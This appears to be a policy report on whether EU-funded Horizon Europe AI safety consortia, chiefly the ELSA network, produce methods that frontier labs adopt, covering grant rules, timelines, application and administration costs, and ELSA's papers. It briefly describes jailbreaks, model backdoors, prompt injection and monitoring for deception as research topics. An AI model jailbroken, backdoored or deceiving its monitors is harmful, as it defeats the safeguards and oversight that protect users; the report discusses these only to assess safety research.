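# Can publicly funded research consortia produce AI safety work that frontier labs adopt?

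## Research consortia, frontier labs and what counts as adoption

A research consortium is a group of legally separate organisations, usually universities, research institutes and companies, that share one grant, one work plan and joint obligations to the funder. The European Union funds much of its collaborative research this way through Horizon Europe, its research and innovation programme for 2021 to 2027, and some of that money goes to work on safe and trustworthy AI. Frontier labs are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They rely on safety methods, which are techniques, tests, datasets and tools that make a model safer or measure how safe it is. How effectively consortia produce methods that frontier labs use depends partly on the quality of the research and partly on how the results reach the labs.

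The question matters to any government with a limited budget for AI safety, because the money for a consortium could instead go to a single university team, a state institute that tests models, or a regulator with the power to demand tests. A handful of companies decide which safeguards go into the most capable models, so even a good method does little for the safety of those models if it never reaches these companies. It may still help a hospital or a carmaker, and the project may train people whom a lab or a regulator later hires. Those benefits are real, but a government should know when it is paying for them rather than for safer frontier models.

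The European Commission's *Commission launches over €290 million to boost EU tech sovereignty and beyond* announces two Horizon Europe calls for proposals that opened on 17 November 2026 and close on 18 March 2027. Four AI topics share €107 million, and one of them is frontier AI with "safety by design". The topic text on CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, suggests work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model), interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and the risks of models that act as agents, all of which frontier labs also work on. But the intended user is different. In the version reproduced by Ideal-ist, a network that helps applicants find partners, the aim is "sovereign frontier AI", meaning models developed in Europe. The four AI topics together receive less than one per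 cent of Horizon Europe's budget for 2026 and 2027, which is about €14.8 billion according to The Brussels Times' *Horizon Europe gains €500m boost as EU expands research agenda* (2026).

### How a Horizon Europe project is built

A project starts when the European Commission publishes a call describing the research it wants. Groups of organisations then compete with written proposals. The Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026) normally requires a group to include at least three independent organisations from three different countries. One must be in an EU member state, and the other two must be in member states or in associated countries, which have signed an agreement to join the programme. The Commission's guidance to applicants gives cooperation across borders, better applications and equal opportunities throughout the EU as reasons for multi-country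 consortia, but not industry's use of the results.

Organisations from most of the world may join a project, but funding is normally limited to those in the EU, associated countries such as the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea, and many low- and middle-income countries. The United States is in none of these groups, so an American company can normally take part only as an associated partner, which does some of the work but receives no money from the grant. *Horizon Europe Condensed* (2026), a guide from the UK Research Office, gives two exceptions: a call may open funding to countries outside these groups, or the company may bring expertise, data or infrastructure that Europe lacks. A European subsidiary can be an ordinary partner unless the call excludes foreign-controlled firms, as some do. The current rules are much stricter for organisations based in China and, with few exceptions,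 bar them from research projects in the digital field.

UKRO explains that the Commission cannot suggest major changes to a winning proposal before the contract is signed, so the plan that the applicants wrote to win the grant becomes an annex to the contract. Partners can later shift money among themselves fairly easily, but shifting tasks may require a formal amendment. A four-year project can therefore commit its members to problems that looked important a year before it began, which is a long time in AI.

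One organisation, the coordinator, signs the grant agreement for the group, and the other partners then accede to it. The European Commission's *HE MGA* (2021), the model grant agreement that all such projects follow, sets out the coordinator's duties. The coordinator monitors the work, passes on all communication with the funder, checks and submits the reports, and distributes the money. It may delegate these tasks only in a few special cases. All partners are jointly responsible for the technical work. If one drops out, the rest must find someone to do its share, and the grant does not increase to cover it. The partners usually also sign a consortium agreement, which covers internal decisions, disputes and who owns what.

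The work plan divides the research into work packages, each with a leader, a budget and a list of deliverables. A deliverable is something the consortium has promised to produce by a set date, such as a report, a dataset or a piece of software. The partners also file periodic technical reports and financial statements, and the funder can review the project, often with outside experts who compare progress with the plan. Reviewers can confirm that a promised tool exists, but it is much harder for them to judge from a progress report whether a frontier lab has any use for it.

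One example is ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, which brought together 26 institutions and companies, according to Lancaster University's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*. CISPA, a German centre for information security, coordinated the project. Lancaster led work package 3, on human agency and oversight, with teams from CISPA, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Birmingham and the Italian university consortium CINI. The project started in 2022 with an EU contribution of €7.4 million, according to the grant record, Research.fi's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*. CISPA's share was €3.4 million, while several members received less than €100,000 each. The companies included the car-parts maker Valeo and the defence group Leonardo. The company closest to frontier AI was the chip maker Nvidia, which joined through its Swiss subsidiary. The record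 lists no EU funding for it.

Horizon Europe funds several types of project, and the type affects how far a result can be developed before the funding ends. A research and innovation action ("research action") aims to produce new knowledge or find out whether a new technology is feasible. *Regulation (EU) 2021/695* (European Parliament and Council, 2021), which set up the programme, allows a research action to go as far as testing a small-scale prototype in a laboratory or simulated environment. An innovation action starts closer to the market, with designs for new or improved products, and may include pilots and large-scale validation. The EU covers all of a company's eligible costs in a research action and 70 per cent in an innovation action, while non-profit bodies get the full rate in both.

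A network of excellence links many research groups around a common agenda and adds training, exchanges and events to the research. The term describes a project's purpose rather than a separate legal form, and ELSA was funded as a research action. Ideal-ist's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* lists a 2025 competition for new ways to evaluate general-purpose models, whose winners were also funded as research actions. Such a grant can cover a working prototype of a safety method and a paper, but someone else generally has to adapt the prototype to a lab's own models and scale.

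Full proposals must normally include a plan for dissemination and exploitation. Dissemination means making results public, for instance in a journal. Exploitation means using them, and its broad legal definition covers further research outside the project, commercial products and work on technical standards. A consortium can thus meet its exploitation duty when another university builds on its dataset, even if no company uses it. If applicants expect exploitation mainly in countries outside the programme, the European Commission requires them to explain why this would be in the EU's interest. This requirement would apply to a consortium that named OpenAI as its main future user.

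### The frontier labs and their safety methods

In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, is close enough to include with them. Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download, and these trail the leaders by some months. All four companies named here are American, so the funding rules above make it hard for most of them to take part. Google can take part most easily, because its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is headquartered in London and the United Kingdom is an associated country.

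The methods these labs use fall into a few families:

- Safety training rewards a model for refusing dangerous requests and for behaving as human raters or written principles prescribe.
- Capability tests measure, before release, whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.
- Red teaming sets people or other models to attack a model and find the prompts that defeat its safeguards.
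- Filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.
- Interpretability tools look inside a model for the internal patterns behind its behaviour.
- Monitoring tracks a model's written reasoning and its actions while it works, to catch deception or misuse.
- Access limits, such as sandboxes and permissions, restrict what a model can reach when it operates a computer.

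Outsiders can contribute to some of these much more easily than to others. Anyone can write a test and publish it. Safety training depends on the lab's own models, data and computers, so an academic group can usually try out a training idea only on a smaller model.

### Four levels of adoption

Adoption here means that a frontier lab uses a method, which it can do to varying degrees. Suppose that three universities with a Horizon Europe grant publish Tripwire, a hypothetical tool that scans a model for backdoors.

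At the lowest level of adoption, a lab cites the method. Its researchers write a paper on backdoors and mention Tripwire among earlier work. They have probably read about the tool, but they may never have run it. At the next level, the lab uses the method in its research. The same team runs Tripwire on a few experimental models, which customers never use, to see whether the team's own detector does better.

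At the third level, the lab uses the method to test a model it plans to release. Its safety staff scan the model with Tripwire before launch and publish the result in the system card, the lab's account of how it tested the model and what safeguards it applied. The result can now affect a decision about a real product, although the lab may also publish the result and ignore it. At the fourth level, the lab builds the method into training or deployment, so the method changes the model that people use. For example, the lab might scan every version of a model during training and retrain any version in which Tripwire finds a trigger.

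The levels need not come in order, and some are easier to observe than others. Citations are tempting as a measure because they are public and easy to count, but they show the least. System cards are also public. Training is mostly secret, so a method could reach the fourth level without anyone outside the lab finding out. Labs also rewrite other people's tools in their own code. If a lab uses Tripwire's idea in its private scanner, it has adopted the method, but the only public evidence may be a footnote or a remark by an engineer. A lack of public evidence is therefore only a weak sign that a method hasn't reached the fourth level. It is a somewhat stronger sign at the third level, where a lab has a reason to name the test it ran.

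A lab can reach each level by choice or because a law requires it. A documentation rule could oblige a lab to cite the methods it considered, and a regulator could order it to study one, to run Tripwire before release or to keep running it afterwards. The EU has begun to move towards such requirements. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* that the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and the French national testing laboratory, LNE, will develop evaluation tools and assess the cyber risks of advanced models on demand. They work for the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the programme could lead to compulsory audits before release. Voluntary use is stronger evidence that a lab found a method worth its engineers' time, because compulsory use mainly reflects a regulator's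 judgement.

### Additionality

Even when a lab has clearly adopted a result, it can be unclear how much credit the grant deserves. Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the funding. Suppose the Tripwire paper thanks five funders. Horizon Europe paid a doctoral student, a national agency paid the professor, a public computing centre provided computing time, a foundation covered travel, and a company provided access to a model. All five can list the paper among their successes. Without the Horizon Europe grant, the paper might never have appeared, or it might have appeared six months later, or exactly as it did.

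ELSA illustrates this difficulty. According to its description on Research.fi, the project built on ELLIS, an existing European network of machine-learning researchers with more than 100 organisations. ELLIS fellows and scholars held 113 grants from the European Research Council, the EU body that funds individual scientists. Researchers of that standing would have published a good deal on AI security even without a new consortium.

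The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) states in a section heading that the supported activities "would not have been possible without EU funding". The subheadings cover cross-border networks and the scale of support. The claim is plausible for networks, since few groups in three countries would form a consortium if no funder asked them to. It is much harder to infer that a particular method would not exist without the funding. Under the evaluation's glossary, patent applications filed before a project began are inputs to it and should not be counted as its results. The same rule is useful for safety methods developed before a project began.

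The best check would compare funded teams with similar teams that just missed out. Such teams exist because some proposals pass every quality threshold and are rejected only because the budget runs out. But each AI topic has only a handful of winners, too few to support firm conclusions. The value of adoption also depends on what the lab would have done without the funded work. A lab with hundreds of researchers might have invented its own backdoor scanner a few months later, in which case public funding only made one available sooner. That can still be worthwhile if a dangerous model was due for release in the meantime.

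### Output, adoption and cost

Three tests apply to any programme that funds safety research in the hope that frontier labs will use it. The output test is whether the programme produced a safety method that an outsider could apply to the kind of model these labs train. An excellent paper on safer driving systems may still fail this test. The adoption test is how far up the four levels the method went, and whether the lab had a choice about using it. The cost test is what the result took in public money, researchers' time and delay, including the coordination cost, which is the time and money partners spend on working together rather than on the research.

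The cost test is useful only as a comparison. Seven million euros for one widely used test could be good value, or a small team might have built the same test for a tenth of that. Additionality applies to all three tests, because a government should count only the output and adoption that its money caused. The tests are also narrower than the programme's own aims. The European Parliament and Council intended it to advance scientific excellence, strengthen research links across Europe and get new technology into European industry, especially smaller firms. A consortium may achieve those aims without influencing any frontier lab.

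## The time and labour a consortium takes

A consortium that applies to Horizon Europe waits about a year between the opening of a call and the signing of the grant, and the research then takes another three or four years. During that year, people in every partner organisation spend weeks on a proposal that will probably be rejected. The winners then spend part of the grant on reports, accounts and meetings. Any organised research takes some of this time and labour, so the useful figure is how much more a large consortium takes.

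### From work programme to final report

The European Commission publishes a work programme, usually covering two years, that describes each topic it intends to fund. Its departments draft the topics after consulting outside groups and the public, so they reflect what seemed important some time before anyone could apply. Once the call opens, applicants have a few months to find partners, divide up the work and write the proposal.

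After the deadline, outside experts score the proposals on scientific quality, expected impact and the credibility of the plan. The European Commission has five months to tell applicants the result and three more to sign grant agreements. The target time to grant, from the proposal deadline to the signed agreement, is therefore eight months, or 245 days. According to the Commission's interim evaluation, the average was 240 days as of January 2025, and 77 per cent of grants had met the target. The part of the programme that pays for AI consortia averaged 244 days. The previous programme, Horizon 2020, was quicker, averaging 187 days, or 209 without its scheme for small firms.

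Work doesn't always begin when the agreement is signed. A university may wait until the money is certain before recruiting doctoral students, and recruitment can take several more months. ELSA's first periodic report covered the 18 months to February 2024, a period that ended more than two years after the deadline for ELSA's proposal. A final report follows the end of the project.

The table compares ELSA's calendar with that of the frontier AI topic that opened in November 2026. The later dates for the new topic assume that the Commission takes the full 245 days and that the project starts soon afterwards.

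| Step | ELSA | Frontier AI topic |
|---|---|---|
| Call opens | 22 June 2021 | 17 November 2026 |
| Deadline for proposals | 21 October 2021 | 18 March 2027 |
| Target date for signature | 23 June 2022 | 18 November 2027 |
| Research starts | 1 September 2022 | around the end of 2027 |
| Planned end | 31 August 2025 | around the end of 2030 or 2031 |
| End after extension | 31 August 2026 | |

### ELSA and the arrival of ChatGPT

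The Commission wrote ELSA's call when few people outside the field had used a large language model. In the call text, listed on CORDIS as *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, it asked for "safe-by-design and secure-by-design AI, data and robotics systems" and didn't mention language models. It suggested three subjects: technical robustness and safety, techniques that protect privacy, and human agency and oversight. According to its CORDIS project record, ELSA's proposal used the same three headings for its research programmes and applied them to six use cases: health, autonomous driving, robotics, cybersecurity, multimedia and document intelligence. Following the call this closely was a sensible way to win the competition, but it meant that a text from June 2021 set the outline of research that continued until August 2026.

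OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three months after ELSA began. The call allowed the network to develop its roadmap during the project, so it had some room to respond. The privacy team began working on foundation models (large general-purpose models that other software builds on) and on generating artificial data that reveals nothing about real people. ELSA's first periodic report attributes these additions to changes in the wider research environment.

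A year after it started, the ELSA network published its research agenda, *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023). About five of its 52 pages deal with language models and defences for them, including a warning that these models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data, the weakness behind prompt injection. The agenda treats language models as a case study, placed after the three original challenges, and keeps all six use cases. By then the network was running a platform with datasets and competitions for those use cases, and starting again would have taken a lot of time and work.

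ELSA's researchers therefore changed direction faster than its official structure did. A professor can write a paper on chatbots under a heading such as "robustness" without asking anyone, but moving a work package or a promised dataset to a new subject is harder and may require an amendment. ELSA also had more freedom than most projects because it was a network of excellence with a broad agenda. A consortium that had promised one tool for one kind of model would have had less room to adapt.

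In the same periodic report, ELSA asked for at least one extra year, and the Commission agreed. *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026* (Engel, 2025) lists language models, generative models and the AI Act among the subjects members could pursue in that year, and mentions the advice ELSA's experts were giving the AI Office. The extension let the network do more work on the technology that had appeared just after ELSA started, but the Commission announced it in June 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

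As a grant nears its end, people also have to start applying for funding again. When ELSA still had four months to run, some of its members were already spending time on the next competitions. Angelov (2026), in the April 2026 presentation *ELSA*, listed one follow-on proposal under review at the Commission, another in negotiation and a German one in preparation.

### How much AI changes in the meantime

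An eight-month wait matters more in a field that moves quickly. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025.

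The figure of two is rough. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and a lower estimate of 1.4 when METR included models from other labs. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

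If the estimate of two is right, as much progress happens in the 245 days between deadline and signature as happened in 16 months of the earlier period. With the lower estimate of 1.4, the equivalent is about 11 months. A three-year project under the new frontier AI topic would end about four years after the call opened, which at double speed equals eight years of progress at the earlier pace. These equivalents could be larger, because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year.

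ELSA went through an earlier acceleration in AI capabilities. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on the group's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. ELSA was about halfway through its original three-year term in April 2024, and nobody writing a proposal in 2021 could have planned for the change.

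However, some safety research goes out of date more slowly than the rest. A collection of prompts that defeat one company's safeguards may be useless after the next release, while a mathematical guarantee about how far an attacker can change a model's output could remain useful for decades if it still applies to newer kinds and sizes of model. ELSA's agenda argues for foundational work on these grounds. The consortium calendar suits such research much better than it suits testing the latest models, and a funder could choose topics accordingly. The new frontier AI topic includes jailbreaks and the risks of agents, where the details change from one model to the next, so some of the plans consortia submit in March 2027 will need rewriting before the grant begins.

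### What an application costs

The best figures on labour come from the European Commission's interim evaluation of Horizon Europe. The Commission sent a survey to everyone who had applied to the programme and matched 17,254 answers about preparing proposals to its own records. Respondents estimated their working days by choosing a range, but the sample is large and includes unsuccessful applicants, whom a survey of current projects would miss.

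The median coordinator of a consortium spent 36 to 45 person-days on a proposal, and the median partner spent 16 to 25. The most common answer among coordinators, though, was "above 65 person-days". The coordinator's workload depended more on the number of partners than on the amount of money requested, with every 15 extra partners adding about 10 days. Coordinators who won had typically spent more time than those who lost, which gives future applicants a reason to spend more.

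ELSA had 26 founding members. In a proposal of that size, one coordinator spending 36 to 45 days and 25 partners spending 16 to 25 days each would use 436 to 670 person-days. The adjustment for size adds perhaps 10 more for the coordinator, bringing the total to 446 to 680, or two to three years of work for one person at 215 working days a year. The total is rough because it adds medians together, but the partners clearly account for most of it. Inviting another university adds only a little to the coordinator's workload, while the new partner takes on several weeks of work.

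The labour behind each funded project also includes the work on proposals that lost. The evaluation's totals imply that Horizon Europe had received roughly 90,000 proposals. By January 2025 it had funded just over 15,000 projects, according to ACA's *Horizon Europe's significant economic and societal benefits*, a summary by a European association for academic cooperation. About one proposal in six succeeded. At that rate, applicants spend 2,700 to 4,100 person-days on winning and losing proposals for each consortium of 26 organisations that is funded, or 12 to 19 years of one person's time. Losing teams recover some of this effort when they reuse their text and apply again with the same partners.

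ELSA faced much less competition. DevelopmentAid's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres* (2021), a copy of the EU's entry for the call, lists only two proposals for the topic and a budget of €9 million. If the rival consortium was as large as ELSA, the two proposals together took about 900 to 1,360 person-days. The Commission's method of converting saved time into money implies a rate of about €346 a day. At that rate, both proposals would have cost roughly €310,000 to €470,000, or 4 to 6 per cent of ELSA's €7.4 million. With six proposals of this size, the share would be 13 to 19 per cent. The number of competitors can therefore affect the total cost more than how efficiently any one consortium writes its proposal.

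The Commission estimates that applications cost €34,000 to €50,000 for every million euros it commits across the whole programme. Sixty per cent of applicants found the effort proportionate to the complexity of the project, but 44 per cent found it disproportionate to their chance of winning, and only a third found it proportionate to that chance. About half rely on a dedicated department in their organisation for help, and 17 per cent hire consultants or other experts. A small AI safety group that has never applied before can't spread the cost of a grants office over hundreds of proposals, as a large university can.

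### What it costs to run the grant

The evaluation also collected 5,161 usable answers from grant holders on what share of the project budget went on administration. The median answer was 6 to 10 per cent for nearly all parts of the programme. Coordinators of consortia reported 11 to 15 per cent. The Commission combined the answers, applied them to all the projects signed so far, and estimated that administration took 9 to 12 per cent of total project cost. This figure is an average, so the projects with the heaviest administration pull it above the median.

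Estimates of administrative costs can depend heavily on how the question is worded. The final evaluation of Horizon 2020 put these costs at €135 million to €215 million for the whole programme. The new estimate for Horizon Europe is €4.75 billion to €6.47 billion, at least 22 times as much, and covers only projects signed in the first part of the programme. The Commission attributes the difference mainly to better data and a redesigned question, not to a real increase in paperwork. The new figures are probably more accurate, but they aren't precise enough to show whether Horizon Europe is more or less bureaucratic than Horizon 2020.

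At the Commission's rates, winning and losing applicants for a €10 million research action together spend €340,000 to €500,000 on proposals. Administration during the project costs another €900,000 to €1.2 million, bringing the total to between €1.24 million and €1.7 million. The grant pays for the administration, which leaves €8.8 million to €9.1 million for everything else. Universities, companies and their other funders pay for the proposals, which the grant doesn't cover.

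A single laboratory with the same €10 million would also have to do much of this work. It would need to hire staff, pay invoices, obtain ethical approval and report to the funder, and it would have had to write a research plan to win the money. The Commission cautions against treating the whole sum as an avoidable burden. A consortium adds the coordinator's duties, negotiations over the consortium agreement, and amendments when a partner leaves or a task moves.

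Grants to a single organisation give a rough check on how much a consortium adds. Their holders also report administrative costs of 6 to 10 per cent, the same as the median consortium, and their applications take 36 to 45 person-days, the same as for a consortium's coordinator. The extra administration therefore falls mostly on the coordinator. For CISPA, whose share of the ELSA grant was €3.4 million, five extra percentage points would come to about €170,000, or a little over 2 per cent of the whole grant. The difference is larger at the application stage, where five single-applicant proposals for €1.5 million each would take 180 to 225 person-days, compared with 446 to 680 for one proposal from 26 organisations for about the same total. This comparison leaves out the chance of success, which can be low for individual grants too.

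### Coordination inside the research

A survey about administration misses much of the time that scientists spend coordinating with each other. A researcher who flies to a project meeting, or waits three months for another team's dataset, may not count that time as administration. The funder requires some of this coordination. ELSA's call required the project to include tasks to keep it coherent with other networks of excellence and with the EU's partnership on AI, data and robotics. ELSA also set up ethics, industrial and scientific boards alongside its executive board.

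According to the French version of the CORDIS project record, seven of ELSA's 26 organisations were in Switzerland or the United Kingdom and took part without signing the grant agreement. At least one of them, the University of Birmingham, had a different funder; its *ELSA* page lists its funding source as a British government guarantee. The coordinator therefore had to manage one work plan across organisations with different funders.

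The grant was also small once the partners had divided it. It covered the whole period to August 2026, according to the University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project*. After CISPA's share, about €4 million remained for the other 18 organisations that signed the agreement, an average of €56,000 a year each. That is roughly the cost of one junior researcher. Each of these organisations still had to follow the common plan, contribute to reports and keep its own accounts. For a partner with so little money, a few days of meetings a month take up a large part of the working time the grant pays for.

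The best-known research on the scientific effects comes from Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler. Their *Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries* (2005) examined 62 projects that the US National Science Foundation had funded in 1998 and 1999. Investigators reported how they had coordinated the work and what it had produced, including new knowledge, tools and student training. Projects spread over more universities had weaker coordination and reported fewer good outcomes. Projects that combined more disciplines did as well as the rest, so in this sample the difficulty came from working across institutions rather than disciplines. Bringing the researchers together in person reduced the disadvantage somewhat.

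Cummings and Kiesler repeated the exercise with 491 other projects funded by the foundation, in *Coordination Costs and Project Outcomes in Multi-University Collaborations* (2007). Again, projects with more universities tended to have fewer outcomes. They also tended to do less to coordinate, such as dividing responsibilities clearly and sharing knowledge between teams. Cummings and Kiesler found that, statistically, this lack of coordination accounted for the poorer outcomes. This suggests that a consortium can do well if it coordinates enough, though that takes money and time.

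Both studies rely on investigators' reports on their own projects. A later one, *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (2013), counts publications and citations instead. Cummings, Kiesler and two colleagues followed 549 research groups and compared their output before the projects with their output five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more in total, but each additional member added less when the group included more institutions or disciplines. The result for disciplines differs from the 2005 finding, perhaps because the later study measured publications instead of the investigators' own judgement.

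None of this research was an experiment, so larger partnerships may have produced fewer results because they took on harder problems. The American projects also had far fewer universities than ELSA had members, so their results are not a sound basis for calculating the loss for a group of 26. It is still plausible that adding partners reduces output, and one detail in the European survey is consistent with this. In consortia of more than 30 partners, the typical partner spent only 6 to 15 days on the proposal, fewer than in smaller groups. Some members of the largest consortia may have little influence on the plan they must carry out.

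Defenders of consortia reply that partners bring skills and data that no single group has. This is clearly right for some safety research. ELSA studied how several organisations can train a model together without showing each other their data, and testing this realistically requires separate organisations with data to protect. A hospital, a carmaker and a computer science department also know different things about what can go wrong. *Multi-University Research Teams* (Benjamin Jones, Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi, 2008) analysed 4.2 million papers and found that collaborations between universities produced the most highly cited work when they included a top university. But this may be because strong researchers find it easier to attract strong partners, and a paper written by researchers at two or three universities is a much smaller undertaking than a consortium of 26.

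The reply is weaker for research on frontier models. Adding a tenth university doesn't give academics access to a lab's models, and it provides the computing power to experiment at that scale only if the university owns a very large computer. A few groups with complementary skills, plus one partner that can supply models or computing, would get most of the benefit with much less coordination. Horizon Europe already allows this, since it normally requires only three organisations from three countries, but a call for a network covering the whole of Europe encourages applicants to include many more.

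### Lump-sum grants and the programme after 2027

The Commission's main way of reducing paperwork is the lump-sum grant. Under an ordinary grant, the partners report what they spent and the Commission reimburses eligible costs. Under a lump-sum grant, the two sides agree in advance on a fixed amount for each piece of work, and the Commission pays once it is done. The partners no longer file financial statements to the Commission or pay for audit certificates, although they still have to report on the research. By January 2025 the Commission had signed 1,582 lump-sum grants, worth €3.03 billion, but ELSA's grant was not one of them.

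The European Commission estimates from two surveys that lump sums save 14 to 30 per cent of administrative costs. In one, 1,529 holders of ordinary grants reported spending a median of 6 person-days on financial reporting for each organisation in each reporting period. In the other, 210 holders of lump-sum grants who had experience of both systems put the saving at 8 days. For a consortium of 26 organisations with three reporting periods, that comes to 468 to 624 person-days, about as much time as its members spent writing the proposal.

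However, the saving is only 1.6 to 2.1 per cent of the grant, or €160,000 to €210,000 on €10 million. Lump sums are most popular with grant holders in consortia of up to 20 participants, so a group of ELSA's size might be less enthusiastic. Some larger organisations worry about the financial risk if a piece of work remains unfinished, but in completed projects the Commission has withheld less than 1 per cent of the money. In AI research, partners may also hesitate to abandon a task that new models have made pointless if payment depends on completing the work described in the proposal. Grant holders have also said that amendments are difficult, although the Commission sees no sign in its data that lump sums interfere with running projects.

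In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor programme for 2028 to 2034, also called Horizon Europe, with a budget of €175 billion, nearly double the current programme's €93.5 billion. The Commission wants to tie collaborative research more closely to a new European Competitiveness Fund, which would support European industry. It also wants to make lump sums the normal form of payment. The European Parliament and the member states have to approve the programme and its budget.

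A general switch to lump sums would reduce the accounting in every project, but applicants would still compete with long proposals, and researchers at 26 organisations would still have to agree on what to do. The new programme would need shorter applications, quicker decisions and rules that let researchers change their plans without a formal amendment if it is to help with fast-moving safety problems. Its closer link to European industry could also make American frontier labs less likely to be the intended users of the results.

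## What European AI safety consortia have produced

European networks of excellence in AI have produced hundreds of papers, along with datasets, software and policy advice. Only a small part of this output concerns the large language models that frontier labs build. ELSA is the most useful network to examine because safety and security were its whole purpose and its publication list is public.

### ELSA's papers, tools and benchmarks

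ELSA's 26 founding members came from eight countries, according to ELLIS's *ELSA Expands*, and 15 more institutions joined after the Commission extended the project. ELSA's €7.4 million grant supported research on robustness, privacy and human oversight. For robustness, members studied attacks that fool a model, ways to test for such weaknesses, and mathematical guarantees against them. For privacy, they worked on training a model jointly without revealing anyone's data. For human oversight, they built models whose decisions a person can follow, and held workshops and interviews about how AI certification works in practice.

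ELSA's output totals are self-reported. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* gives more than 120 papers by February 2024, and Engel's press release gives more than 220 by June 2025. By June 2026, the project's publication list on CORDIS had 277 entries, or 272 without duplicates. The slides Angelov presented in April 2026 still gave "more than 200" papers, with 80 per cent in top-tier venues. They also listed more than 60 pieces of software and tools, but not the number of users.

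The grant comes to about €27,000 for each of the 272 papers, or roughly half a year of a junior researcher's time, before subtracting travel, administration and funding for start-ups. A machine-learning paper often takes several people many months, so other funders must have paid for much of this research. A few of the papers predate the project. *ML-Doctor*, a study of attacks that extract private information from models, is on the list but was presented in August 2022, a few weeks before ELSA began.

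Most of what ELSA formally promised the Commission was reports. CORDIS lists 20 public deliverables, and only three are datasets, code or new methods. Nearly all the others are documents, such as progress summaries, accounts of communication work and the research agenda.

The benchmark platform is more likely to be useful to outsiders. It opened in June 2023 and lets anyone who registers download a dataset, submit a method and compare results. ELLIS Unit Freiburg's *What is ELSA?* lists an academic and an industrial partner for each of the six use cases. For example, Valeo worked on the perception systems of self-driving vehicles, and Yooz, which makes invoice-processing software, worked on answering questions about documents. In a 2023 competition on document question answering, entrants had to train a model across several organisations while either sending as little data as possible between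 them or protecting the privacy of the companies in the invoices. This problem is more pressing for businesses that cannot pool their records than for a frontier lab, which trains its main models on data it already holds.

ELSA also funded small companies. It chose six from 81 applicants in its first call and seven in its second, according to Computer&Automation's *Winners of ELSA's second Industry Call announced*. Only five firms from the first call appear in CISPA's *Successful second ELSA General Assembly in Bowness-on-Windermere* (2024), which describes six months of work with ELSA's experts. Engel's total of twelve firms suggests that one of the original six dropped out. ELLIS's *ELSA Industry Call* (2024) gives a maximum of €60,000 per firm, so the twelve received at most €720,000, nearly a tenth of the grant. The second call focused on the same six use cases as the research. Six ELSA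 results also appear on the Innovation Radar, the Commission's catalogue of promising innovations from projects it funds, but a listing isn't evidence that anyone has bought or used them.

ELSA's advice to the AI Office dealt more directly with frontier models. Its experts studied technical ways to meet the AI Act's rules on marking AI-generated content, joined a panel on loss of control over AI, and spoke at a workshop on evaluating the most powerful general-purpose models. With the non-profit SaferAI, they examined how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. Such advice could influence labs through regulation even if no lab adopts ELSA's tools.

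### How much of the research concerned language models

The table sorts the 272 papers by title. Some titles could go in two rows, so the figures are approximate.

| Main subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Images, video or documents | 95 |
| Language models or agents | 40 |
| Privacy or training across organisations | 33 |
| Malware and network security | 13 |
| Other, including theory, fairness, robotics and law | 91 |

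About 15 of the 40 papers in the second row are about safety, or between 5 and 6 per cent of the whole list. Several produced something a lab could try, and the best known is the work on prompt injection. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* describes a way to mark out a safe region in a model's internal representations and steer the model back when it leaves that region. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught What They Don't Know*, Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues trained models on about a thousand graded answers to give better estimates of their own uncertainty. *CodeLMSec* is a benchmark that finds prompts that lead code-writing models to produce insecure code. All three pass the output test, since a lab could apply them to its own models without the consortium's help.

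Another dozen papers are about training language models or changing their architecture. They include *FineWeb2*, a collection of training text in more than a thousand languages, and several ways to process long texts faster. A frontier lab might find this work more useful than the safety papers, but it makes models more capable or cheaper to run, so adopting it wouldn't count as adopting a safety method.

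The large number of papers on images partly reflects the use cases that ELSA's applicants chose in 2021. It also reflects cost, because a doctoral student can train an image classifier on a single graphics card and test hundreds of attacks on it, but few universities can afford to do the same with a large language model.

Some lessons from research on images also apply to chatbots. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), by Maura Pintor and colleagues, showed that defences often look strong only because the attack used to test them failed for a trivial reason, such as a badly chosen setting. It gave researchers a checklist for spotting this problem, which can also affect tests of a chatbot's safeguards. One co-author, Nicholas Carlini, worked at Google at the time. However, the paper was already circulating in June 2021, the month ELSA's call opened, so it is little evidence of what the grant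 achieved.

### Randomized smoothing, a typical result

ELSA's members particularly emphasized mathematical guarantees. Ad hoc defences tend to start an arms race in which each new attack defeats the last fix, whereas a proof covers every attack of a given kind, including those nobody has thought of. About two dozen titles on the list concern such proofs, known as certificates, and three use a technique called randomized smoothing.

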